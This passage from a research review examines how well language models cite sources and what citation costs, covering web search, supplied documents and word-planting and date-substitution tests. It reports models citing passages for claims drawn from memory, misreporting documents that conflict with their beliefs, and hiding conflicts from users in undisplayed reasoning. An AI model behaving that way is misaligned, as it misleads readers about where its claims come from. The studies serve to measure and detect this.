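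Other errors could make the true rate of unsupported claims higher. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. Grok overstated the support in the other two, one of which was among the 20 claims it had labelled clearly supported. That label covers 82,933 claims. If 5% of them lacked support, the overall rate would rise by about four percentage points, and a sample of 20 is too small to rule that out. Grok also missed about one in six facts when it split the overviews into claims, and nobody measured how well the sources supported those facts.

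The searches may also have been easier than the Stack Exchange questions. Half were about sports, and Google shows an overview only when it is confident in the quality of the response, which it did for only 13.7% of the searches.

### Supplied documents

When a model cites only documents supplied in its context, the judge can read exactly the text the model received, so dead links and changed pages don't affect the score. Scores still vary greatly from task to task.

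Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *L-CiteEval*, tested 11 models on 2,080 examples. Each model received between about 8,000 and 48,000 tokens of text, divided into numbered chunks, and had to cite the chunks that supported its statements. To make short documents longer, the researchers added unrelated text, after filtering out passages that shared many names with the original. A small entailment model then judged whether the cited chunks supported each statement. These are the citation F1 scores for six of the models:

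| Model | One document | Several documents | Summaries | Conversations | One hidden fact | Counting scattered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 56.1 | 41.6 | 56.8 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.4 | 58.6 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 74.3 | 73.2 |
| o1-mini | 31.7 | 48.6 | 24.8 | 47.2 | 29.2 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.1 | 50.7 | 27.9 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.6 | 41.6 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 35.6 | 19.2 |
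| Qwen2-57B | 3.8 | 13.6 | 3.2 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 4.2 |

GPT-4o scored 82.2 when it had to find one fact hidden in a long text, but only 33.5 on ordinary questions about a single document. The second score may understate its performance because some of those questions are about stories. A short passage from a story often makes sense only with the events around it, and a small checking model can easily miss the connection.

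The models differed much less in their answers than in their citations. On questions about a single document, GPT-4o's answers contained 70% of the expected words and Qwen2-57B's contained 62%, yet Qwen2-57B's citation score was about a ninth of GPT-4o's. Tang and colleagues conclude that open models rely more on parametric memory. That may be part of the explanation, but a model can also use the right passage without citing it, as Llama-3.1-8B often seems to have done in the ContextCite experiments.

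These models date from 2024. Newer ones answer far better but still had trouble choosing what to cite. In *ResearchQA* (2026), a test of questions about scientific papers, most models scored close to the maximum for factual accuracy and completeness. They differed more in citation precision, in how much of their answers they cited, and in whether they declined questions they should not answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score. Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the most complete answers but had the lowest citation precision because it cited too much.

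Models can also cite too little. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* reports tests on biomedical questions that each came with five documents. In 81.8% of cases, the models cited only the first two. Every sentence in such an answer may be supported, even if the answer ignores most of the relevant evidence. The study's strict checks could also prevent an answer. When a model failed to produce a valid quotation after several attempts, the system replied that it couldn't answer from the documents. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, about 40% of the retries failed.

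### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can cite as it writes or add citations to a finished draft, whether its sources are supplied or retrieved. Saxena and colleagues compared four methods of each kind. Seven of the eight used Llama-3.1-8B.

They scored the citations against a reference list for each question. "Correctness" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall on that list, and "coverage" is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. The results they highlight are:

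| Dataset | Task | Citing while writing: coverage / correctness | Citing afterwards: coverage / correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Questions with short passages | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| LongBench-Cite | Questions about long documents | 65% / 12% | 78% / 12% |
| REASONS | Citing scientific papers | 97% / 27% | 99% / 26% |
| FEVER | Checking factual claims | 27% / 94% | 74% / 75% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off, in which adding citations after writing an answer covers more of the evidence, but citing while writing is more often correct. Their results show this clearly only on FEVER. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards was better on both measures, and on the other two datasets the two methods were nearly equal in correctness.

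The FEVER result is also hard to interpret. As defined, coverage is almost the same as recall. But if recall were 27%, correctness could not exceed 43% even with perfect precision:

2 × 1 × 0.27 / (1 + 0.27) ≈ 0.43

The reported correctness is 94%, so the team must have calculated coverage in some other way. Coverage is labelled "entailed coverage" in one chart, which may refer to a separate check of meaning. Until the method is clear, the FEVER figures are weak evidence about how much a developer gives up by choosing one approach over the other.

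In the human evaluation, where citing afterwards did better on support, two annotators with experience in checking AI citations also looked for citations to sources outside the reference collection. They found at least one in 37% of the answers with citations added or checked afterwards and in 41% of the other answers. This measure counts even a real and relevant source as a hallucination if it isn't in the collection, so the rate of invented sources may be lower.

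Retrieval made a bigger difference than the timing of citations. When the system cited while writing, adding a search step raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% and coverage on LongBench-Cite from 11% to 58%. LongBench-Cite already supplies the documents, so the search presumably helped the model find the right part of a long text. The experiments used a small model, and a stronger one might need less help.

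"Citing afterwards" can mean drafting from retrieved passages and then adding or correcting the citations, or writing from memory and looking for matching sources later. Worledge and colleagues tested the second method, using GPT-4 to write the answer and a Google service to find the citations. Only 43.4% of the sentences had full support. Gao and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT had the same weakness. A developer who adds citations afterwards should therefore give the model the evidence before it writes.

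### How long people take to check

A supported claim is less useful if the reader needs several minutes to confirm it. Worledge and colleagues measured this time with 31 annotators and 480 questions, including ordinary Google searches, requests for explanations a child could understand, medical questions, and questions that required combining facts from several sources.

The study compared seven systems, whose output ranged from lists of extracts to freely written answers. For any given question, the first five used the same source quotations, so differences among them came mainly from how the answers used that evidence.

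| System | How the answer uses its sources | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Lists passages from the sources | 1, by definition |
| Quoted | Joins short quotations with a few linking words | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | Rewords the quotations and keeps all their content | 1.33 |
| Entailed | Shortens and combines the evidence but adds no new claims | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | Adds claims that the quotations don't contain | 1.75 |
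| GPT-4 with citations added later | Writes from memory, then searches for support | 3.14 |
| Gemini, August–September 2024 | Uses the app's "double-check" feature to find sources | 1.00 |

One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted version gave four quotations about the films and their directors and left the reader to work out the answer. In the entailed version, the answer was no, because one director was Argentine and the other British. This answer is more useful, but the reader has to connect several sources to check it.

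Annotators rated answers from GPT-4 with citations added afterward as much as 200% more useful than the extractive system's quoted answers, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by more than half. They also took up to three times as long to check a sentence as they did with the quoted answers. Rewording the quotations was enough to increase checking time by over 40%. The 200% figure should be treated with some caution because annotators rated usefulness from 1 to 3, which makes 200% the largest possible increase. The researchers may have rescaled the ratings first.

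The usefulness ratings also don't measure whether the answers were correct. Annotators judged whether a response addressed the question, was concise and had a suitable style. Many lacked the knowledge to check the facts, so a confident answer with poor evidence could score well.

Gemini's answers were about as useful as the entailed ones, but only 15.0% of its sentences had full support. This was more than 80% below the entailed system's rate, which must therefore have been at least 75%. An answer can therefore be much better cited than Gemini's and still be about as useful. Gemini's sentences also took longer to check, even though each had only one citation.

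A reader who expects to verify everything may be better off with quotations, even if the answer reads less smoothly. For the lawyer with a supplier's contract, the exact words of the termination clause are probably more useful than a well-written summary. The entailed style better suits someone who needs a conclusion drawn from ten contracts, because a page of quotations would be much less helpful.

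### Why the figures can't be subtracted

Comparing these rates is not a valid way to decide which approach is more reliable, and the results could support either conclusion. AI Overviews had support for 89% of their claims, while GPT-4o had a citation F1 of only 33.5 on questions about supplied documents, which seems to favour web search. But SelfCite's scores of nearly 80 on supplied documents look better than the 61.2% of web citations marked as supported in *Verified Misguidance*.

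The studies count different things. Suppose an answer makes one claim and cites three pages, but only the first supports it. Xu and colleagues' method scores this 100% because the one claim is supported. *Verified Misguidance* checks each citation separately and scores it 33%. Adding a sentence with an uncited claim would not change the 33%, but Worledge and colleagues would count that sentence as a failure.

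Scores also depend on who judges the citations. People gave the LongCite answers an F1 about 15 points higher than GPT-4o did, a larger gap than many of those between systems. In tests with 585 questions about documents of up to 63,000 words, Wang and colleagues found that changing the length of a citation can have a similar effect.

The questions and models also differ. Trending searches about sports have little in common with expert questions about law, and results from a 2024 model are a poor guide to those from a 2026 one. No simple correction can remove all these differences, because they interact. For example, a lenient judge may change scores only slightly for short factual answers but substantially for summaries.

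#### A matched test

*Verified Misguidance* proposes separating the effects of search and writing by keeping the retrieved passages fixed while changing the model, then doing the reverse. The researchers couldn't do this with commercial products, whose search systems are closed. A team with its own search system could do it and compare supplied and retrieved evidence at the same time.

The lawyer's archive of 50,000 contracts would work well for this. The researchers would freeze the archive, write questions about it, and identify the sentences needed to answer each one. They would then give every question to the same model under three conditions:

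| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Supplied | The full contracts that contain the answer |
| Retrieved | A search tool for the whole archive |
| Replayed | The passages found in the retrieved condition, supplied as documents without a search tool |

Comparing the supplied and replayed conditions would show how the choice of evidence affects citations. Comparing the retrieved and replayed conditions would show whether running the search also affects them. It might, because a model that searches also has to write queries and may have irrelevant results left in its context window.

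Every condition would need the same instructions, sentence numbering and limit on citation length. The same judges would grade all the answers without knowing which condition produced them, and people would check a sample if a model did most of the grading. The results would have to include questions for which the search found nothing useful, because otherwise a system could get excellent citation scores by declining every difficult question. For the same reason, researchers would need to report how many questions each system answered and how many it answered correctly.

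Using the same questions in every condition also makes smaller differences detectable. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and an answer passes if its citations fully support every statement. On 125 questions, only the answer from supplied contracts passes, and on 75, only the answer from replayed passages does. The supplied contracts are ahead by 50 questions, or 5 percentage points, and the standard error is

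√(0.20 − 0.05²) / √1000 ≈ 0.014

where 0.20 is the share of questions on which the two conditions gave different results. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 8 points, so a test of this size could detect a fairly modest advantage. The result would apply to that model and archive. On the open web, where pages change and many sources are unreliable, the gap could be quite different.

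## Did the model use the source it cites?

A model can produce a claim from parametric memory and then cite a passage that happens to match, which is called post-rationalisation. The citation is misleading about where the claim came from, but a reader who opens the passage won't notice because the passage fully supports the claim.

Readers who check a few citations use them to judge the rest, and post-rationalisation makes that judgement unreliable. It can also hide disagreement between sources. If four retrieved passages give a notice period of 45 days and a fifth gives 30, a model that learned 30 days in training can give that answer and cite only the fifth passage, so the reader won't find out about the other four.

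People rarely check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants asked ChatGPT questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Citations raised trust even when the links were random ones from other people's questions, although relevant links raised it more. Participants used the mouse to check a citation in just under 10% of the answers with citations (193 of 1,976). Even the relevant links played no part in the answers, because ChatGPT wrote each answer before a Google search supplied the links.

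### When support is enough

Some readers don't need to know whether the model used the source it cites. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that corroborate a claim from training documents that contributed to it, and conclude that question answering and fact-checking need only corroboration. Corroboration doesn't depend on the model, because the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model wrote it. Much of the field evaluates citations by corroboration, following Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, who ask annotators whether identified sources support what a model wrote.

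This view is right for a single claim that the reader checks. Someone who wants to know the moon's diameter and finds it on a NASA page has the answer, whether or not the model used that page. But Worledge and colleagues also list tasks that need both kinds of source, including tracing a model's errors and drafting legal documents. A lawyer who asks a model for a rental contract wants sources showing that the terms comply with local law. She also wants to know whether the model borrowed those terms from contracts written for another state.

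Where an answer came from matters most when a document departs from common knowledge or usage, as the lawyer's contract would if it defined a month as four weeks. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and two other models on texts that give common words new meanings. Without the definitions, the models made stable errors, and measures of their confidence didn't reliably reveal them. On one set of questions, the definition from the source raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 70% to 97%, while a definition the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%.

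### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved passages and cite them. They used real search questions from the Natural Questions dataset. One was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, placed it among the passages and asked again. The model gave the same answer and now cited the Nixon article as well.

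They tried this with three kinds of passage:

| Where they planted the words | Model cited the planted passage |
|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% (273 of 476) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% (290 of 525) |

The planted passages seldom contained enough to answer the question. When Command R+ received only the planted passage, it reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it received passages it had originally cited.

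Wallat and colleagues' claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness overstates their result. They measured how often the model cited a planted passage. They also excluded every case in which the original statement didn't reappear in the new answer, and including those cases would lower the 57% to 39%. Command R+ also cites an average of three passages per statement, so it could cite a planted passage without dropping a better one.

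#### The reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. They took the four consecutive words with the most characters in total from a cited sentence and added them to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited.

When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned the Joker but neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the context window.

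A model might cite an edited passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. To allow for this, they also measured how often the model cited the same passage without them, and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

The second term is zero by design for passages that the sentence hadn't cited, because taking the added words out restores the original prompt, and the model, which always chose the most probable token, repeats its original answer. The control rate was 0.2% for passages swapped in from unrelated questions.

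The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited in another sentence. When a citation anywhere in the answer counted, the model cited the planted passage 79% to 90% of the time. The control rate was 100%, because the model had cited these passages all along. Without the control, a study could have reported the 90% as evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the main version of the test, with uncited passages, on the base model and on three search agents that other teams trained from it. The first three question sets draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web pages.

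| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

They give a pooled rate of 10.7% for the base model and call it exploratory, because pooling wasn't part of their original plan. Their published counts add up to 170 of 1,987 claims, or 8.6%, so they must have weighted the data in some other way. The pooled figure matters less than the fivefold gap between RAGTruth and HAGRID, which shows that no single rate describes a model. RAGTruth's answers are longer and its passages come from a wider range of sites, but four question sets are too few to tell which of these lowers the rate.

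Training rewarded the agents for correct answers but not for accurate citations, and their citations were no more faithful than the base model's. The only statistically clear difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did three percentage points worse. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven points, but it could have missed a small improvement. The agents also couldn't search during the test. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

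#### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the cartoon could be a clumsy way of following the prompt's instruction to answer from the passages, since the edited cartoon summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the". They haven't checked by hand how often this alternative explanation fits.

A moved citation also doesn't show that the claim came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article about him and then chosen a citation by matching words. The test shows that citations sometimes follow surface wording, so a citation is poor evidence of where the claim came from. The result doesn't necessarily mean that 14% of ordinary citations on Natural Questions are wrong, because the model had cited the right article before the edit. A researcher has to change the fact to find out whether the claim came from memory.

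### Changing a date and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did exactly that. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. It replaces that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question again from the edited passages.

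If the new answer contains the false number, the claim came from the passages. If it still contains the original number, which is no longer in the passages, the claim came from memory. The researchers discard cases where the number also appears in the question or where the new answer contains neither number. For the lawyer's contract, the same test would involve changing 60 days to 45 wherever the notice period appears, then asking about it again.

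Both outcomes occurred with Qwen2.5-7B. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The answer is wrong but faithful to its sources. When the edited passages dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model answered 1037, the date in the original passages, and cited two passages that no longer contained that date.

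Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 questions from ASQA.

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 6 of 498 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 27 of 417 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% | 38 of 456 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 426 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% | 56 of 420 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 70 of 446 |

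Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with model size. The evidence comes mostly from the two ends of the size range, and the differences between the three largest models are less certain. A larger model stores more information from training, so it can answer more questions without the passages. Other factors also matter, since the Llama model's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

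The four largest models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. The presence or absence of a citation therefore doesn't indicate whether a claim came from memory. Wallat and colleagues would prefer models to leave claims from memory uncited or to list "model memory" as the source.

#### How the size of the change affects the rate

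The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the dates:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that ignored the passages would give the date from memory however much the researchers changed the date in the passage. The rise therefore suggests that the models often compared the passage with memory and rejected it when its date became implausible. Rejecting an impossible date is sensible, so the figures for small changes better estimate how often a model answers from memory in ordinary use.

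Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference, with rates of 9.1% for one passage and 7.7% for ten.

The largest Qwen model, 14B, sometimes gave the planted answer with a warning that it might be wrong, which the researchers hadn't planned for. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. It added such a warning in about a quarter of its cases, while the 7B model did so only once. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because they assert the planted number. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

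Three people who hadn't designed the study judged 120 of the 14B model's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 mismatches, they attributed the claim to the model's memory, while the test attributed it to the passages. Most of these answers repeated the planted number while objecting to it.

#### The titles that gave the answer away

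An earlier version of the test gave rates roughly twice as high because it changed the number in the body of each passage but not in the title. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" had 2029 in its text, a model that answered 2016 could have read the year in the title, but the test still counted that answer as coming from memory.

The team found the mistake when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them because of it. They then edited the titles as well and dropped questions that contained the original number.

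| Model | Questions | Corrected rate | Uncorrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% |

The uncorrected rates were all between 12% and 22%, so Abbas and colleagues at first thought the result was stable across question sets. Anyone adapting the test to contracts would need to check for similar leaks, such as a notice period that also appears in a heading, a schedule or the file name.

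### Why ordinary checks miss it

Changing a fact and asking again takes an extra answer for every claim, so it would be useful to detect memory claims more directly. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of doing this. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over the six models for some of the methods:

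| Method | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| Necessity | How much removing the cited text lowers the claim's probability | 0.59 |
| Leave-one-out | The largest drop in probability from removing one passage | 0.61 |
| Sufficiency | How well the cited text alone preserves the claim's probability | 0.67 |
| Contrast over the sentence | How the passages change the probability of the whole sentence | 0.67 |
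| Contrast at the number | How the passages change the model's prediction of the disputed number | 0.79 |

#### Entailment checks

The entailment check was useless for detecting whether the model had used the source it cited. Three other entailment models did no better. The researchers think this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote, so the citation passes the check.

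That explanation fits ordinary passages but not this experiment, where the edit had removed the remembered number from every passage. The passage Qwen2.5-7B cited contained the claim's number for none of the 35 claims drawn from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims drawn from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The small entailment models missed plain contradictions, many of which a stronger model would probably catch.

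Catching them would not help much in practice, because ordinary passages contain no planted contradictions. When the passage and the model's memory agree, the citation correctly passes even a perfect entailment check, because the check tests only whether the passage supports the claim.

#### Ablation

Ablation, which ContextCite and SelfCite use to find or grade citations, seems better suited to checking whether the model used the source it cites. Yet leave-one-out scored only 0.61, and ContextCite, run on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507.

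Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing a passage doesn't force the model to choose between two answers. If other passages contain the same fact, or the model remembers it, the claim stays probable whether or not the model had relied on the removed passage. Replacing 1037 with 1866 does force a choice. Ablation was designed to measure how much a passage contributes to the probability of a claim, and the low scores don't mean that it does this badly.

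The best methods compared the model's prediction of the disputed number with and without the passages. If the passages hardly change the prediction, the model had probably memorized the number. Comparing predictions for the number alone worked better than averaging over the sentence, because most of the other words give no evidence of the source.

This method has two weaknesses. In the test, it is given the number to examine, but a system in use would have to examine every number. For Qwen2.5-7B, examining every number lowered the score from 0.760 to 0.668. More seriously, the method detects what the model has memorized, which is different from what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but for 191 of those its answer still followed the edited passages.

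#### Why flagging did not pay

A system could use the best detector to warn readers about suspicious citations. Whether that helps depends on the detector's precision, p, the share of its warnings that are correct. If missing a memory claim is c times as harmful as a false warning, the average gain from each warning is

p × c − (1 − p) = p × (1 + c) − 1

which is positive only when p > 1 / (1 + c). If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half of the warnings must be correct. The best precision in the study was 45%, so 100 warnings would include 45 correct ones and 55 false alarms. Flagging made matters worse for all six models.

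High precision is hard to reach when few claims come from the model's memory. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims do, and a detector catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. It raises 49 correct warnings and 138 false ones, a precision of 26%.

A lawyer may consider a missed warning worse than a false one, because a false warning takes her a minute to check against the contract, while a missed one could cost her client money. If a miss is three times as bad, warnings are worthwhile at any precision above 25%. With that weighting, flagging reduced the error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% for every other model, and not at all for three of them.

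### How one model decides to cite

The planting results suggest that a model may choose citations by matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model a question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", first with a short document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and then with an irrelevant document. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

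Their method, activation patching, copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other. If this makes the model more likely to begin a citation, those values help to control the decision. They measured the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the strength of that preference in one run. A score of 0 means the copied values changed nothing, and a score of 1 means they fully restored the behaviour seen with the relevant document.

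The decision develops in three stages:

- In the early layers, the model registers that a name in the question also appears in the document. The question is identical in both runs, yet changing the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation.
- In the middle layers, many components add to the signal. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no single head could bring it back alone.
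- In the late layers, the signals combine at the end of the answer and tip the model towards a bracket or a full stop.

The internal values at the answer ("Kampala") were not among the most important for the citation, though they should have been if the citation depended on where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer. If so, a citation would mean little more than that the document and the question mention the same thing.

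They adjusted the strength of these components and confirmed that the components control citing. Multiplying their outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and multiplying the outputs of a stricter selection of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. On HotpotQA, where an answer needs several documents, the first adjustment raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, but almost all answers still had incomplete or wrong citations.

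The evidence for a separate citation process is incomplete, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer. Their documents also made matching names an unusually good strategy. The irrelevant ones were about unrelated subjects, so a model could pick out the relevant ones by checking for "Uganda". A sentence about Uganda's population would be a harder test, since it shares the name but doesn't answer the question. Llama might use more of the document's meaning when names aren't enough.

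### What this means for supplied and retrieved passages

All three experiments gave the model fixed text before it answered. The passages in the planting and substitution tests came from a search, but the model would have received the same prompt if a user had pasted them in. The results therefore apply to both approaches, and supplying one's own documents does not protect against post-rationalisation.

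The content of the documents probably matters more than how they reached the context window. In the substitution test, 13.2% of the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages came from memory, compared with 2.9% of its other claims. A model can't have memorised the notice period in an unpublished contract, although it may have learned what such contracts usually provide. It is much more likely to have memorised facts from Wikipedia, whether a search finds the article or the user uploads it.

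If an agent controls its own search and already has an answer in memory, it may write queries that find pages agreeing with that answer. The retrieved passages would then reflect its memory before it had cited anything, a problem that these tests exclude.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and claims. The substitution test was run on open models of at most 14 billion parameters. It works only when a number appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers had such a number, but only 16.5% of the answers to ELI5's requests for explanations did. The low rates on ELI5 and QAMPARI are based on four and three memory claims, respectively. Nobody has shown that the results for numbers, such as dates, also hold for arguments or summaries.

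#### Larger models

The rise within the Qwen family doesn't show how often the largest commercial models answer from memory. Other studies have tested such models with documents that contradict what the models learned in training, but didn't ask for citations.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models news questions with passages that contained a false answer. When the prompt allowed GPT-5.1 to use both the passage and its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer for 42.7% of questions about events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of questions about later events. Like Qwen, it followed the passage less often when it had relevant knowledge from training. A prompt that told it to check the passage, but to answer only from the passage or decline, raised the rate for the earlier events from 42.7% to 74.8%. The same prompt cut its accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly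 because the model declined to answer more often.

Users often get no warning when a document contradicts the model's memory. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with documents that contradicted facts the models reliably got right. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their remembered answers most often. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models identified it considerably more often in their reasoning, which many chat products hide, than in the explanation they gave the user.

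A model can also misreport a document when it disagrees with the contents. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet accurately conveyed only 66.7% of official-looking documents that made a conflicting claim. When prompted to reason step by step first, Claude accurately conveyed only 10.3% and often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

These results show that large models sometimes override a document, but not whether they then cite it. The substitution test could show whether they do, and it requires only changing a date, asking again and comparing the model's answers. The detectors that Abbas and colleagues compared need token probabilities, which commercial providers generally don't reveal.

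## What does each approach cost to run?

Supplying documents takes little setup, but the model has to process all of them for every question. Retrieval reduces this to a few passages, but someone has to build a search system and keep it up to date.

### What each approach needs

Context-only citation needs a model with a context window large enough to hold the documents, and software that extracts text from the files. When a document changes, the developer replaces the file. Turning citations on adds little to the bill. According to Anthropic, it slightly increases the number of input tokens, because it adds instructions and splits the documents into sentences. The quoted text doesn't count toward output tokens, or toward input tokens when it is sent back to the model later in the conversation.

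Retrieval needs software to split the documents into passages, an embedding model to turn the passages into vectors, an index, storage and a search service. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the top results more closely and reorders them.

The search index needs upkeep. When a new contract replaces an old one, someone has to remove the old passages from the index and add the new ones, or searches will keep returning the outdated clause. Changing the embedding model means indexing the whole collection again.

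*Retrieval from Within* (2026) compares how the computing work grows. Suppose the documents have N tokens, the question has Q, and a search returns k passages of L tokens each. The work of reading the prompt grows in proportion to

- (N + Q)² when the prompt contains all the documents
- (Q + kL)² when it contains only the retrieved passages

Retrieval also requires encoding the collection once, and that work grows in proportion to N × L. Doubling the length of a long document can quadruple the computation needed to process it, but most providers charge a flat rate per token, so the bill only doubles.

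### The token tax study

Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, measured what a small manufacturer would pay for answers about machine safety. They used 162 questions with expert-validated answers, covering a manual mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm. Some questions require one section of a manual, and others require several.

The study compared three ways of giving a model evidence. Semantic retrieval finds passages with a similar meaning to the question, and keyword retrieval finds passages with matching words. Long-context prompting puts the full text of all three manuals in the context window for every question. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered every question with each method, producing 972 answers. GPT-5 Pro then judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was helpful.

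| Method | Model | Correct | Helpful | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Mini | 75.9% | 79.6% | $0.1864 |
| Long context | Nano | 70.4% | 75.9% | $0.0498 |
| Semantic retrieval | Mini | 67.3% | 76.5% | $0.0070 |
| Semantic retrieval | Nano | 63.6% | 71.6% | $0.0019 |
| Keyword retrieval | Mini | 62.3% | 75.9% | $0.0072 |
| Keyword retrieval | Nano | 59.3% | 71.0% | $0.0019 |

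Across both models, long-context prompting was correct 73.1% of the time and semantic retrieval 65.4%. Long-context prompting cost 26 times as much as semantic retrieval because the model read about 248,000 input tokens per question instead of 8,400. Hamilton and colleagues call this extra cost the "token tax".

The difference in accuracy is unlikely to be chance. Only the long-context answer was correct in 52 of the 324 matched pairs, and only the semantic retrieval answer was correct in 27 (p = 0.005). The evidence is probably a little weaker than that p-value suggests, because the test assumes the pairs are independent and each question appears twice, once for each model. The judge also marked some sensible refusals to answer as wrong, because a few of the experts' answers relied on information that wasn't in the manuals' text.

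Paying for more evidence may have helped more than paying for a larger model. Nano with the full manuals was correct slightly more often than mini with semantic retrieval, but cost seven times as much per question.

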